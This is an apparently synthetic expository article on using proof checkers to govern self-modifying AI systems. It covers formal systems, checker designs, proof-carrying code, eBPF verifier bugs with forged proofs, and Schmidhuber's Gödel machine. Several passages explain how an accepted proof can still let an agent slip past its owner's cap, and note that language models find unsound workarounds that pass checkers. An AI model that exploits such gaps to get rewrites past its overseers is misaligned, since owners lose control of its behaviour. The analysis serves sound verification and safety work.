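# Proof-Checked Self-Modification and Trust in the Proof Checker

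## Proofs, proof checkers and programs that change themselves

A self-modifying program can replace parts of its own code while it stays in use. If the program is an AI system that spends money or runs machinery, its owner has reason to ask what would stop it from installing a bad rewrite. One possible safeguard is a proof requirement, under which the system installs a change only if a proof checker accepts a proof of a stated theorem about that change. A proof checker, or verifier, is a program that reads a purported proof in an exact artificial language and accepts or rejects it. The Gödel machine, a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, follows a rule of this kind.

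The rule is meant to replace the system's own judgement about its rewrites with a mechanical test. The test depends on axioms, code and hardware, any of which can be wrong.

### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system consists of a language, some axioms and some rules of inference. The language determines which strings of symbols count as statements. The axioms are the statements a proof may start from, and each rule permits a step from earlier statements to a new one. Trinity College Dublin's *Formal systems* defines a proof as a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm be able to decide whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step correctly applies a rule, which makes it possible for a machine to check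 proofs.

Here is a very small formal system about payments. It has two axioms:

- Axiom A: Request 7 is over the limit.
- Axiom B: If request 7 is over the limit, then the routine refuses request 7.

It also has two rules. Modus ponens permits the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Conjunction permits the step from "p" and "q" to "p and q". A four-line proof in this system runs as follows:

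1. If request 7 is over the limit, then the routine refuses request 7. (Axiom B)
2. Request 7 is over the limit. (Axiom A)
3. The routine refuses request 7. (Modus ponens, lines 1 and 2)
4. Request 7 is over the limit and the routine refuses request 7. (Conjunction, lines 2 and 3)

A checker compares lines 1 and 2 with the list of axioms, symbol by symbol, and finds a match for each. For line 3, it confirms that line 1 has the form "if p then q", that line 2 is the same p, and that line 3 is the same q. For line 4, it confirms that the two halves are lines 2 and 3. If line 3 had been about request 8, the comparison would have failed and the checker would have rejected the whole proof. The procedure does not depend on what a request or a limit is. The checker would accept the same four lines even if request 7 were in fact under the limit.

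Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Harrison, in *Formal Proof* (2008), treats statements and proofs as numbers and writes Proves(m, n) for "m is a valid proof of n". A program can decide that relation for any m and n. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that, even for ordinary first-order logic, no program can decide for every n whether n has a proof. A program can still search by trying m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which will stop if n has a proof and run forever if it doesn't.

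### Consistency and soundness

A formal system is consistent if it does not prove both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless as a filter, because it proves every statement in its language. Suppose a system proves both p and its negation, and let q be any statement at all:

1. p
2. not p
3. p or q (line 1 is enough, since an "or" needs only one true side)
4. q (line 2 rules out p, which leaves q)

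The statement q could be "total payments never exceed 100" or its negation. A checker for that system would accept a proof of either, even if its code had no bugs.

A single bad declaration can make a proof system accept anything. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of a declaration that acts as a proof of any formula, including "false". Careful people make such mistakes too. Harrison recounts that Gottlob Frege's system for the foundations of mathematics was inconsistent because it allowed the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

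A formal system is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. The payment system above is consistent because its two axioms do not conflict, but it is unsound if request 7 was under the limit. Logicians and programmers also call a checker sound if it accepts only proofs that are valid in its formal system. A sound checker can therefore accept a proof of a false statement if the formal system is unsound.

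### Two ways to build a checker

Almost everyone who writes long formal proofs uses a proof assistant, a program that fills in small steps by search and calculation while the user steers it with short commands called tactics. Proof assistants grow large, and large programs have bugs. Harrison points to the danger of an infinite regress, in which software used to verify other software needs verifying itself. Designers confine the risk to a kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks every proof and whose errors can let false theorems through. A bug elsewhere can waste the user's time or produce a proof that the kernel rejects.

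One design stores the proof. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes the proof document, which is the script a person writes, from the proof object, which is the full low-level derivation. In the proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq, tactics build a proof object piece by piece and the kernel then verifies it, according to Rocq's manual. Because the proof object is a file, someone who distrusts the whole proof assistant can write a small program to check it again. A proof assistant that allows this meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Lean is another proof assistant of this type, and Lean (2026) names three programs that check its proofs, besides the reference kernel, and invites anyone to submit more.

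Proofs written out in full for a checker can be very long. Appel and colleagues wrote a checker in 803 lines of the programming language C and tried it on a collection of lemmas about machine code. The full proof ran to 287,285 lines, several hundred times the length of the checker. The length was manageable, since the program checked the proof in about ten seconds on a 2003 desktop computer.

Robin Milner had met the same problem in 1972 with far less memory. His proof assistant at Stanford, called LCF, ran on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte, and stored proofs filled it. For its successor at Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep the theorems and throw away the proofs. This is safe only if nothing except a proof can produce a theorem, and Milner used the programming language to guarantee this. He made "theorem" an abstract data type, a kind of value that other code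 can create only through a fixed list of functions. Those functions were the axioms and inference rules of the logic.

*The LCF Approach to Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 2001) gives a small example of the approach for reasoning about equations. Six functions return a theorem. One of them, `trans`, takes a theorem that a = b and a theorem that b = c and returns the theorem that a = c. Another, `sym`, turns a theorem that a = b into one that b = a. A seventh function only unpacks a theorem so that other code can read it. A tactic may call these functions in any order, millions of times, and may contain any number of mistakes. If it uses a formula where a theorem is required, the language's type checker reports an error and the code does not compile.

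An LCF-style system produces no proof file that a sceptic could check elsewhere, so the sceptic has to trust its kernel and, as Pollack (1997) points out in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, the type discipline of the programming language it is written in. A stored proof object can be checked by a different checker on a different computer. That suits a proof requirement, where the party that finds the proof should be separate from the party that decides on installation. Specialists still disagree about which design is safer in practice. The argument intensified again in July 2026, when a false refutation of a famous conjecture passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) uses this episode to argue for Milner's LCF approach.

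### The trusted computing base

A guarantee's trusted computing base is all the code, hardware, axioms and definitions whose failure could make the guarantee false without anyone noticing. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on these parts being correct, whether or not anyone has good reason to believe they are.

Appel and colleagues describe a checker that examines a proof P of a theorem T in a logic L. An adversary may supply P, but the recipient has to obtain L and T from a trusted source, because an adversary could otherwise add an inconsistent axiom to L or replace T with something irrelevant or empty. The recipient must also trust every definition that T uses. In their own system, the axioms and definitions came to 1,865 lines, more than twice the length of the C program that did the checking. Pollack similarly argues that a reader who trusts the checker can skip the lemmas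 and the body of the proof, but must still read the assumptions, the final statement and the definitions behind it.

### An agent with a spending cap

For example, an agent might buy things for its owner with a total spending cap of 100. Before each payment, a small routine adds up all past payments and the new one, and refuses the payment if the total is over 100. This becomes slow as the payment history grows, so the agent writes a replacement that keeps a running total. Under the proof requirement, the agent must submit a proof with the new code.

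Let the requested amounts be non-negative whole numbers $a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots$, and let $s_k$ be the running total after k requests, with $s_0 = 0$. The new routine approves request k+1 exactly when $s_k + a_{k+1} \le 100$. If it approves, then $s_{k+1} = s_k + a_{k+1}$, and if it refuses, then $s_{k+1} = s_k$. The theorem is that $s_k \le 100$ for every k and every sequence of requests.

The proof is by induction. The total starts at 0, which is under the cap. Suppose the total is at most 100 after k requests. If the routine refuses the next request, the total does not change. If it approves the request, it has already checked that the new total is at most 100. So the total stays within the cap for request sequences of any length, which no amount of testing on sample requests could establish.

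Working software follows the same pattern. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) prove by a similar induction that a small permission routine always denies access if its list of policies contains a "deny", and they compare it with Cedar, the authorization language of Amazon Web Services. Cedar's developers release a new version only when its Lean model, proofs and tests all pass. The proofs cover a 1,700-line model, but customers run a separate 15,700-line program written in Rust. About 100 million automated comparisons a night test whether the two agree.

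### Where an accepted proof can mislead

After the checker accepts the agent's proof and the new routine starts running, the owner could still lose more than 100 in any of the following ways.

| Place | What the owner relies on | How the cap could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The formal theorem matches what the owner meant by a cap | The theorem counts approved amounts and leaves out the bank's fees |
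| Axioms about the world | The assumptions about the agent's surroundings are true | The running total goes back to zero when the agent restarts |
| Logic | The formal system is consistent and its logical rules are sound | A contradiction among the axioms gives every routine a proof, good or bad |
| Checker code | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through an induction with a missing case |
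| Platform | The compiler, operating system and processor run the checker as written | A compiler error turns a rejection into an acceptance |
| Installation | The code that runs is the code the proof is about | The updater installs a different file from the one the checker examined |

The restart is easy to overlook. The induction began from $s_0 = 0$, but the total paid is zero only before the first run. If the agent loses its memory of past payments and begins again from zero, the theorem still holds for each run, and the owner pays 100 every time. Harrison describes the general situation as a chain of four items: the actual requirements, a mathematical specification, a mathematical model, and the actual system. Proof connects the middle two. The bank's fees fall into the gap between requirements and specification, and the lost running total falls into the gap between model and system.

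Lean's developers have written a comparable list for mathematics. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes increasingly strict checks. In everyday use, a pair of tick marks in the editor shows that the kernel has accepted a proof. A further command prints every axiom the proof depends on, which reveals any axioms the user has added and any use of `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing part of a proof. The strictest procedure builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the computer, and then compares the theorem it proves with a copy that the owner wrote separately. The manual lists five things the owner must still trust after this procedure: the soundness of the logic, the kernel's code, the comparison tool, the sandbox, and the owner's own statement of the theorem.

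That list doesn't include axioms about the world because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't need them, but a theorem about payments does. Paulson makes the same distinction when he calls wrong definitions a lesser worry in mathematics, where most definitions come from within the field, and a major one when someone formalises a real-world problem.

The manual also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends the same protection against both. The reason, according to Freer and Subramanian, is that a language model will find workarounds that make its code compile, including unsound ones, even when it has no intention to deceive. A person who makes an honest mistake is unlikely to enter the exact input that triggers a kernel bug. A search process that keeps trying until something passes is more likely to find that input, and a self-modifying agent uses such a process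 to write its proofs.

### Five kinds of judgement

The question of whether a proof requirement removes the need to trust "the agent's judgement" is too coarse to answer as it stands, because an agent that rewrites itself makes five different judgements. Pollack separates two of them when he divides belief in a machine-checked proof into whether it is a derivation in the given formal system and whether the theorem it derives means what people claim.

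The agent comes to believe that its proof is valid. For the running total, it believes that the induction covers every case and that each step follows.

The agent may choose which theorem to prove. It could prove that $s_k$ never exceeds 100, or that no single payment exceeds 100, which is easier to prove but far weaker. For a spending cap, the owner can write the theorem once and prevent the agent from changing it. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes an interactive prover that does something similar on a small scale. The prover keeps the original goal separate from the proof search and checks the finished proof against that goal. There is no ready-made theorem for a change to how the agent plans its week, so someone, possibly the agent, has to write one.

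The agent may choose the assumptions its proof relies on, such as that the running total survives a restart or that the bank carries out each approved payment exactly once. Lean can print the axioms behind a theorem, but the list doesn't show whether they are true of the agent's bank.

The agent also chooses which change to propose, and many routines keep payments under 100. One refuses every request, so $s_k$ is always 0 and the proof is one line. Another spends the whole budget on the first supplier to ask. The theorem holds for both of these routines as well as for the one the owner would have wanted.

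Finally, the agent may find no proof. No general method can tell it whether one exists, so it cannot always know whether to keep looking. It can continue searching, ask the owner, settle for a weaker theorem, or add an assumption that makes the proof go through. It can also keep the old routine, which is often the cautious option. But if the old routine sometimes pays the same invoice twice, the duplicate payments can continue for as long as the agent keeps searching.

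## How proof-carrying code removes trust in the author of a program

A checker can replace an agent's belief that the proof for its own rewrite is valid, but not the agent's other judgements about the rewrite. Researchers solved a simpler case in the 1990s, in which one party writes a program and another runs it. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) looked at operating systems that let users load their own code into the kernel, the central program that controls the whole computer (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Code runs faster there, but one bad write to memory can damage anything on the machine. Necula and Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which the program arrives with a proof of its safety and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

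### From a safety policy to a checked program

The recipient first publishes a safety policy with three parts. The first is a precondition, which lists what the recipient promises will be true whenever it calls the program. The second is a set of axioms and rules that a proof may use. The third is a generator, a program that reads machine code and produces a formula. If the formula is true, the code never accesses memory it shouldn't.

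Necula and Lee define "safe" using an imaginary processor that behaves like a real DEC Alpha, except that it checks memory accesses. It tests a condition rd(a) before reading address a and wr(a) before writing to it, and stops if a test fails. A program is safe if it never fails a test. Once someone has proved that every test would succeed, the real processor can run the program without the tests.

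Their small example is a table in which each user has an entry made of two words, a tag and a data word. Users may read both words of their own entry, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The operating system puts the address of the entry in register $r_0$, and the data word is 8 bytes further on. Apart from a clause saying that $r_0$ holds a valid 64-bit number, the precondition is:

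$$rd(r_0) \land rd(r_0+8) \land (\text{tag} \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(r_0+8))$$

The user's program adds 1 to the data word if it is writable:

1. Put the address $r_0+8$ in $r_1$.
2. Load the data word from $r_0+8$ into $r_0$.
3. Load the tag from $r_1-8$ into $r_2$.
4. Add 1 to $r_0$.
5. If $r_2$ is zero, jump to instruction 7.
6. Write $r_0$ to the address in $r_1$.
7. Return.

The generator works backwards from the end. Instruction 7 requires nothing, and instruction 6 requires $wr(r_1)$. Because of the jump in instruction 5, that requirement applies only if $r_2$ is not zero. Instruction 4 changes nothing, since the formula doesn't yet mention $r_0$. Instruction 3 adds $rd(r_1-8)$ and replaces $r_2$ with the tag, instruction 2 adds $rd(r_0+8)$, and instruction 1 replaces $r_1$ with $r_0+8$ throughout. The result is:

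$$rd(r_0+8) \land rd(r_0+8-8) \land (\text{tag} \neq 0 \Rightarrow wr(r_0+8))$$

The author has to prove that this follows from the precondition for every value of $r_0$ and every state of memory. Almost all of the proof is immediate. Only the step $r_0+8-8=r_0$ needs care, because 64-bit arithmetic wraps around when a number gets too large. The equation holds only if $r_0$ is a valid register value, and Necula and Lee's rule includes that condition.

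The author sends the code and the proof together. The recipient runs its own copy of the generator on the code, checks that the proof proves the resulting formula, and can then run the code at full speed any number of times. Necula and Lee wrote proofs in a notation called LF, in which checking a proof amounts to checking types. Their checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds on this example.

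### Why a hostile author gains nothing

Necula and Lee's safety theorem states that if the formula has a proof under the policy's rules and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, then the program never gets stuck. The theorem has no premise about who wrote the program or why.

Suppose an attacker deletes instruction 5, so that the program writes the data word whatever the tag is. The generator now produces a formula that requires $wr(r_0+8)$ unconditionally. The precondition doesn't imply this when the tag is zero, so no proof exists if the rules are sound. Attaching the old proof doesn't help, because it proves a different formula. The attacker could also reorder instructions without changing the formula, or write a new program with a valid new proof. The recipient would accept either program, and both would be safe.

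The recipient no longer has to trust the author's honesty or competence. It doesn't have to trust the author's compiler either, since the proof is about the compiled machine code. The SPIN operating system, by contrast, accepted extensions written in the safe part of the language Modula-3 and relied on a trusted compiler to translate them. Another alternative is a digital signature, which shows where a program came from. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula calls this approach weak because trusted people, and compilers written by them, can make mistakes or act maliciously.

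The argument depends on several conditions on the recipient's side:

- The recipient writes the policy. Necula and Lee suggest that an author might propose a new policy, but the recipient would then have to establish that the new policy implies some basic notion of safety.
- The recipient has its own generator and checker and runs them where the author cannot alter them or their verdict.
- The recipient runs exactly the code it checked, and keeps the promises in the precondition.
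- The rules are sound, and the generator and checker work correctly.

The owner of the agent with the spending cap could meet the first three by keeping the theorem, the checker and the installer on a machine that the agent can't write to. They are harder to meet in a Gödel machine, because the same program is both author and recipient.

Even when the recipient meets all of these conditions, the guarantee covers only what the policy asks for, as with the spending cap.

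### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that look at each message arriving from a network and decide whether an application wants it. Filters run very often, so speed matters. The policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It allowed only forward jumps, which guarantees that the filter finishes. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language:

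| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They put a typical proof at about three times the size of the code. On 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University, the filters ran about ten times as fast as the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses at run time. They were about 25% faster than filters made safe by software fault isolation, which inserts extra checking instructions into the code. Necula reports that they were twice as fast as filters written in Modula-3, partly because a proof can use the fact that every packet is at least 64 bytes long to show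 that a read is in bounds. The programmers could not express this fact in Modula-3's types, so the compiler left run-time checks in.

The recipient checks the proof only once. Counting the time for that check, the proof-carrying TCP filter became faster overall than the BPF version after 1,200 packets, the Modula-3 version after 10,500 and the software fault isolation version after 28,000. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took only about half a minute.

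The experiment shows less about how hard the proofs are to write, because the filters were tiny and had no loops. Necula and Lee's own theorem prover, which they call a toy, found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds, but sometimes got stuck until a programmer gave it another fact about arithmetic. For a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, a person had to write the loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. In the spending-cap proof, the invariant was that the running total is at most 100. The checksum routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's standard version, and checking its proof took 3.6 milliseconds.

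### Appel's objection

The facts the programmers added became axioms, and the recipient has to trust axioms. Necula admits he chose the arithmetic rules "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, objected that much larger parts around the small checker also had to be right. In a proof-carrying system for Java from the company Cedilla Systems, the generator alone was 23,000 lines of C. Appel and Wang (2002), in *JVM TCB*, put that system's axioms at 700 lines and its proof checker at 1,400, so the checker was less than 6% of the code and rules involved in checking a program. A bug in the generator would produce the wrong formula, and a perfect checker would then accept a correct proof of it.

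Users also had to trust the typing rules. A typical rule says that if address x points to a pair, then the contents of x have the type of the pair's first member and the contents of x + 1 have the type of its second. The proof checker accepted such rules without proof. Their designers had proved them sound on paper, for simplified versions of the type systems, but no machine had checked those proofs.

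Appel's alternative, foundational proof-carrying code, starts from ordinary higher-order logic with a few axioms of arithmetic and describes the processor inside that logic. If r is the state of the registers and m the state of memory, the description specifies when one instruction takes the machine from (r, m) to a next state (r′, m′), which Appel writes $(r,m) \mapsto (r',m')$. The safety policy is part of this description. A load instruction, for instance, has a next state only if its address is readable. A state is safe if the machine can never reach a dead end from it:

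$$\text{safe-state}(r,m) \equiv \forall r',m'.\ (r,m)\mapsto^*(r',m') \Rightarrow \exists r'',m''.\ (r',m')\mapsto(r'',m'')$$

Here $\mapsto^*$ means any number of steps, including none. Machine code is a list of numbers, and a program is safe if loading that list anywhere in memory and starting it gives a safe state. Only the list changes from one program's safety theorem to another's, so the recipient doesn't need a generator to produce the theorem.

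The program's author must spell out in the proof the reasoning that the generator used to do, and the checker examines it. The author must also prove the typing rules. Appel defines a type as a set of values, so the rule about pairs becomes a lemma that the author proves from that definition. An author can even use a type system that the recipient has never seen. However, the proofs are longer and take much more work to write.

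### What the line counts measure

The checker that Appel and colleagues built in 2003 was for this foundational version. They count every line that a recipient would have to trust:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Logic | 135 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| How numbers encode Sparc instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| **Specification, total** | **1,865** |
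| Parser | 428 |
| Type checking and comparison of terms | 167 |
| Building and handling the proof's data structure | 111 |
| Main program | 54 |
| Input and output | 29 |
| Error messages | 14 |
| **C program, total** | **803** |
| **Everything** | **2,668** |

The part that decides whether a proof is valid takes 167 lines. Describing what the processor's instructions do takes six times as many, and a mistake in that description could make a valid proof worthless.

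For comparison, Appel and Wang counted the lines of code that several Java virtual machines rely on to run untrusted Java programs safely. Sun's HotSpot had the most, at 229,000, because its optimising compiler works inside the virtual machine and a bug in the compiler could break safety. The Cedilla system, which already used proof-carrying code, had the fewest, at 36,000. Kaffe, the smallest conventional machine, had 47,800, including 5,000 that Appel and Wang estimated for a verifier its developers had not yet written.

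Comparing 2,668 lines with these totals exaggerates the difference, because the Java figures include a garbage collector, which recycles memory, and a core runtime system, while the 2,668 lines include neither. Appel and Wang's design target for a complete foundational system was 3,600 lines. That target covers only type safety, which stops a program from reaching into memory or private data directly. A program can also do harm through the functions that give it access to files and networks. Appel and Wang thought a foundational system that included the code for those functions could plausibly have 65,000 lines.

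A recipient can use a line count to estimate how much there is to read. Appel and Wang call it a very crude measure and a poor guide to the quality of the code. The count also depends on notation. Appel and colleagues first wrote their specification in about 1,700 lines, using a shorthand that left out many types. Expanding the shorthand automatically produced 11,000 lines, and relying on the program that expands it would have meant trusting another 5,000 lines of code. They rewrote the definitions by hand instead, which took 1,865 lines. They also avoided what they describe as millions of lines of axioms about particular sums and products by adding 55 lines to the checker that do the arithmetic directly. The addition is clearly worthwhile, but an error in one of those 55 lines could affect a vast number of calculations.

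Appel and colleagues also cite a finding that early Java-enabled browsers averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, HotSpot would have about 76 such bugs and the foundational checker about one. That is a large improvement, but one bug may be enough for a hostile author who can study a copy of the checker.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux routinely checks untrusted code in eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), a system that lets users load programs into the operating-system kernel for networking, monitoring and security. A verifier examines each program before it runs. If the verifier accepts the program, a compiler inside Linux translates it into machine code. The author supplies no proof, so the verifier must determine without one whether the program is safe.

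The verifier follows every path through the program without running it. For each register, it records the lowest and highest possible values and which bits have known values. This is fast, but it doesn't track how the registers' values depend on each other. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two blocks of data, one after the other, into an 800-byte space. The first block takes up u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at u and has at most 800 − u bytes, so it can never go past byte 800. The verifier records the second block's starting point and length as 0 to 800 each, adds them to get a possible end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program even though it is safe.

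Accepting an unsafe program is a more dangerous mistake. *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes Agni, a tool that turns the verifier's C code into logical formulas to check whether the verifier tracks values soundly. Its developers ran it on 16 versions of Linux, and it is now part of the verifier's routine automated testing. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine kinds of bug in programs that the verifier had accepted, and developers have since fixed eight. The worst copied about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory out to ordinary programs for every filename it handled. Some of these bugs got through because the policy allowed them. For example, one rule lets certain privileged programs read memory that nothing has yet written to. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) adds that many practical risks, such as timing conflicts or interactions with other parts of Linux, arise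 only when an accepted program runs.

Several recent projects propose that programmers supply proofs with their programs. *VEP* (2025), by Wu, Feng and colleagues, describes a set of tools that verifies programs annotated by their programmers and a lightweight proof checker that checks the result. Hamza and Zavalia (2025) infer the proofs automatically in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, so only the checker needs a secure environment.

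A proposal from Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf* keeps the existing verifier and asks for a proof only when the verifier is about to reject a program. The verifier writes a formula that is true when the program reaches that point and fails the safety check. A solver outside the kernel then tries to prove that no values can make the formula true. Such solvers have more than 500,000 lines of code, but Linux doesn't have to trust the solver, only a proof checker of about 5,000 lines. For the program with the 800-byte space, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. With these proofs, Linux could accept 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The proposal's purpose differs from Necula and Lee's, though. Linux still has to trust the old verifier, and now the proof checker has to be correct too.

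Sun argued that the checker would be easy to maintain because its 50 rules are independent of one another, and reported that automated tools had found no memory errors. When Cai and colleagues tried to describe the checker formally, they found 13 bugs, including several memory errors. That is about one bug for every 400 lines, far worse than the rate for the early Java browsers, although not all 13 let a false proof through. The checker skipped some proof steps entirely, so it accepted any equation the author wrote there. Another bug was that a rule for comparing two products ignored wraparound. In 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 is −128, which is less than 0 × 2, but the rule could be used to prove that it is not. Necula and Lee had attached a condition to their subtraction rule to prevent this kind of mistake.

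Cai and colleagues used this false equation to build a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for every formula, including one that is always true. In tests on a version of Linux with Sun's patches applied, the kernel accepted their forged proofs. Anyone who could submit such a proof could have loaded an unsafe program, although Sun's patches enable the feature only for privileged users.

Their replacement, Keel, accepts proofs in the same format, and they proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if the formula cannot be satisfied. With Keel, Linux reached the same verdicts on 1,588 program files as it did with the old checker, and it rejected the forged proofs. Keel's trusted parts still include the eBPF verifier that writes the formula, the definitions of computer arithmetic and of the C language, the description of the Linux functions that Keel calls, the program that prints Keel as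 C code, and the C compiler.

Cai and colleagues used the AI tools Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to help write the checker and its proofs. They set the goals and chose the theorems themselves, and they say they do not rely on the AI tools for the correctness of the proofs because Lean checks every one. The AI tools thus correspond to Necula and Lee's untrusted author, and Lean corresponds to the recipient's checker, though Cai and colleagues do not include Lean in their list of trusted parts.

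## The Gödel machine and its claim that verification is trivial

Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It is a general problem solver that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The paper's fifth version, from December 2006, describes one such machine in detail.

### The machine and its axioms

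The machine runs from time step 1 to a final step T, which its designer may not know in advance. Its whole memory at time t is a string of bits, $s(t)$, which includes the clock reading, the latest input from the environment, the latest output, and the software, p.

The initial software has two parts. A problem solver deals with the environment, and it can be any existing learning algorithm, even a poor one. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for a provably better replacement. "Better" means higher utility, which is usually the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

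$$u(s,Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\ \middle|\ s, Env\right]$$

Here $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward received at step $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ is the expected value if the environment follows the probability distribution $\mu$. The machine does not require $\mu$ itself, only a set M of distributions that contains it.

To prove anything about its future reward, the machine needs axioms about itself and its surroundings. The initial software contains six classes of them:

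| Class | What the axioms describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the memory changes from one step to the next | The instruction pointer goes up by 1 unless there is a jump or an overflow |
| Reward | The costs of computing and acting, and the value of certain inputs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a particular two-bit input is 11 |
| Environment | How the outside world can react to the machine's outputs | The environment is an unknown but deterministic computer program |
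| Uncertainty | Standard arithmetic, calculus, probability theory and operations on strings | The usual rules for calculating an expected value |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at step 1, including the software | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 at step 1 |
| Utility | The overall goal | The formula for u above |

The initial-state axioms require the software to contain a description of itself. Schmidhuber points out that this is possible, since a program can include a routine that prints the program's own code.

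### How the machine looks for a proof

The proof searcher produces proofs indirectly, by trying out small programs called proof techniques, which may or may not produce a useful proof. Every technique w has a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs. If the programming language has K instructions, a technique of length l has probability $K^{-l}$.

The search runs in phases i = 1, 2, 3, .... In phase i, the searcher runs every technique $w$ whose probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$, for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps each, and then undoes whatever the technique wrote in temporary storage. A technique with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. Because of this limit, a technique that would run forever can't stop the others from running.

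If some technique w can find the proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most a fixed multiple of f/P(w) steps. Schmidhuber calls this an optimal order of complexity, because P(w) does not depend on how hard the problem is. The search can still be hopelessly slow. In a language with ten instructions, a technique 50 instructions long has a probability of $10^{-50}$, so the search could take about $10^{50}$ times as long as running that technique alone. Schmidhuber answers that the machine may find a proof that it should replace its searcher with a faster one.

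### The six instructions and the switch

A proof technique can read any part of the memory. It can write freely only to its own temporary storage, and it has six special instructions for working on a proof:

- `get-axiom(n)` adds the nth axiom to the proof.
- `apply-rule(k, m, n)` applies the kth inference rule to theorems m and n and adds the result. If the rule doesn't fit those theorems, the machine stops the technique.
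- `delete-theorem(m)` removes theorem m to free memory.
- `set-switchprog(m, n)` copies part of the temporary storage into a variable called switchprog, which holds the program that would carry out the rewrite.
- `state2theorem(m, n)` reads bits m to n of the memory and adds a theorem about what they contain.
- `check()` tests whether the latest theorem is a target theorem and, if it is, starts the switch.

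A target theorem has this form:

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)]$$

The variable switchbit is a single bit. If it is 1 at time $t_1$, the machine runs switchprog, and if it is 0, the machine keeps searching. The symbol $\oplus$ sets this bit to the given value and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The theorem is therefore that running switchprog at $t_1$ has a higher utility than continuing to search. A relaxed version replaces > with ≥, so that the machine changes itself once it has proved that the change does not lower utility.

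The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that the speedup is worth the few steps needed to install it, whatever the exact utility.

When `check()` finds a target theorem, it first checks that enough time is left before $t_1$. It then sets switchbit to 1, waits until the clock has passed $t_1$, and hands control to switchprog. This program may overwrite the proof searcher, the axioms, the six instructions and everything else in memory except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the input.

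### What "trivializing proof verification" means

According to Schmidhuber, the six instructions make it "impossible to insert an incorrect theorem into proof, thus trivializing proof verification". He repeated the sentence almost unchanged in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009).

The argument for this claim is that a technique supplies only numbers, and the instructions produce the text of each theorem. In the small formal system about payments, with its two axioms, a technique could run `get-axiom(2)`, `get-axiom(1)` and `apply-rule(1, 1, 2)`. If rule 1 is modus ponens, the third line of the proof is "The routine refuses request 7". No choice of numbers would produce the same line about request 8. `check()` examines only the form of the last line, because every line was valid when the machine added it.

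This is Milner's idea from LCF, and it has the same drawback for a sceptic. The machine may have deleted most of the proof by the time it reaches the target theorem, so there may be no proof object for a separate checker to examine. Rerunning the technique does not reliably recover the proof because, as Schmidhuber notes, the same technique can yield a different proof if it reads parts of the memory that have changed.

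If the instructions work as described, every theorem in the proof follows from the stored axioms by the stored rules. That is a real guarantee, and it holds however foolish or devious the proof technique is. But it makes "incorrect" mean "not derivable". For the theorems to be true as well, several other things have to be right:

- The axioms must be true.
- Someone must have coded the rules correctly. A version of modus ponens that forgets to compare the two copies of p would let a technique derive things that don't follow.
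- The interpreter that runs the techniques must prevent them from writing to the proof or to switchbit by any other route.
- The hardware must behave as the hardware axioms describe, both when it runs the instructions and when it stores the theorems.

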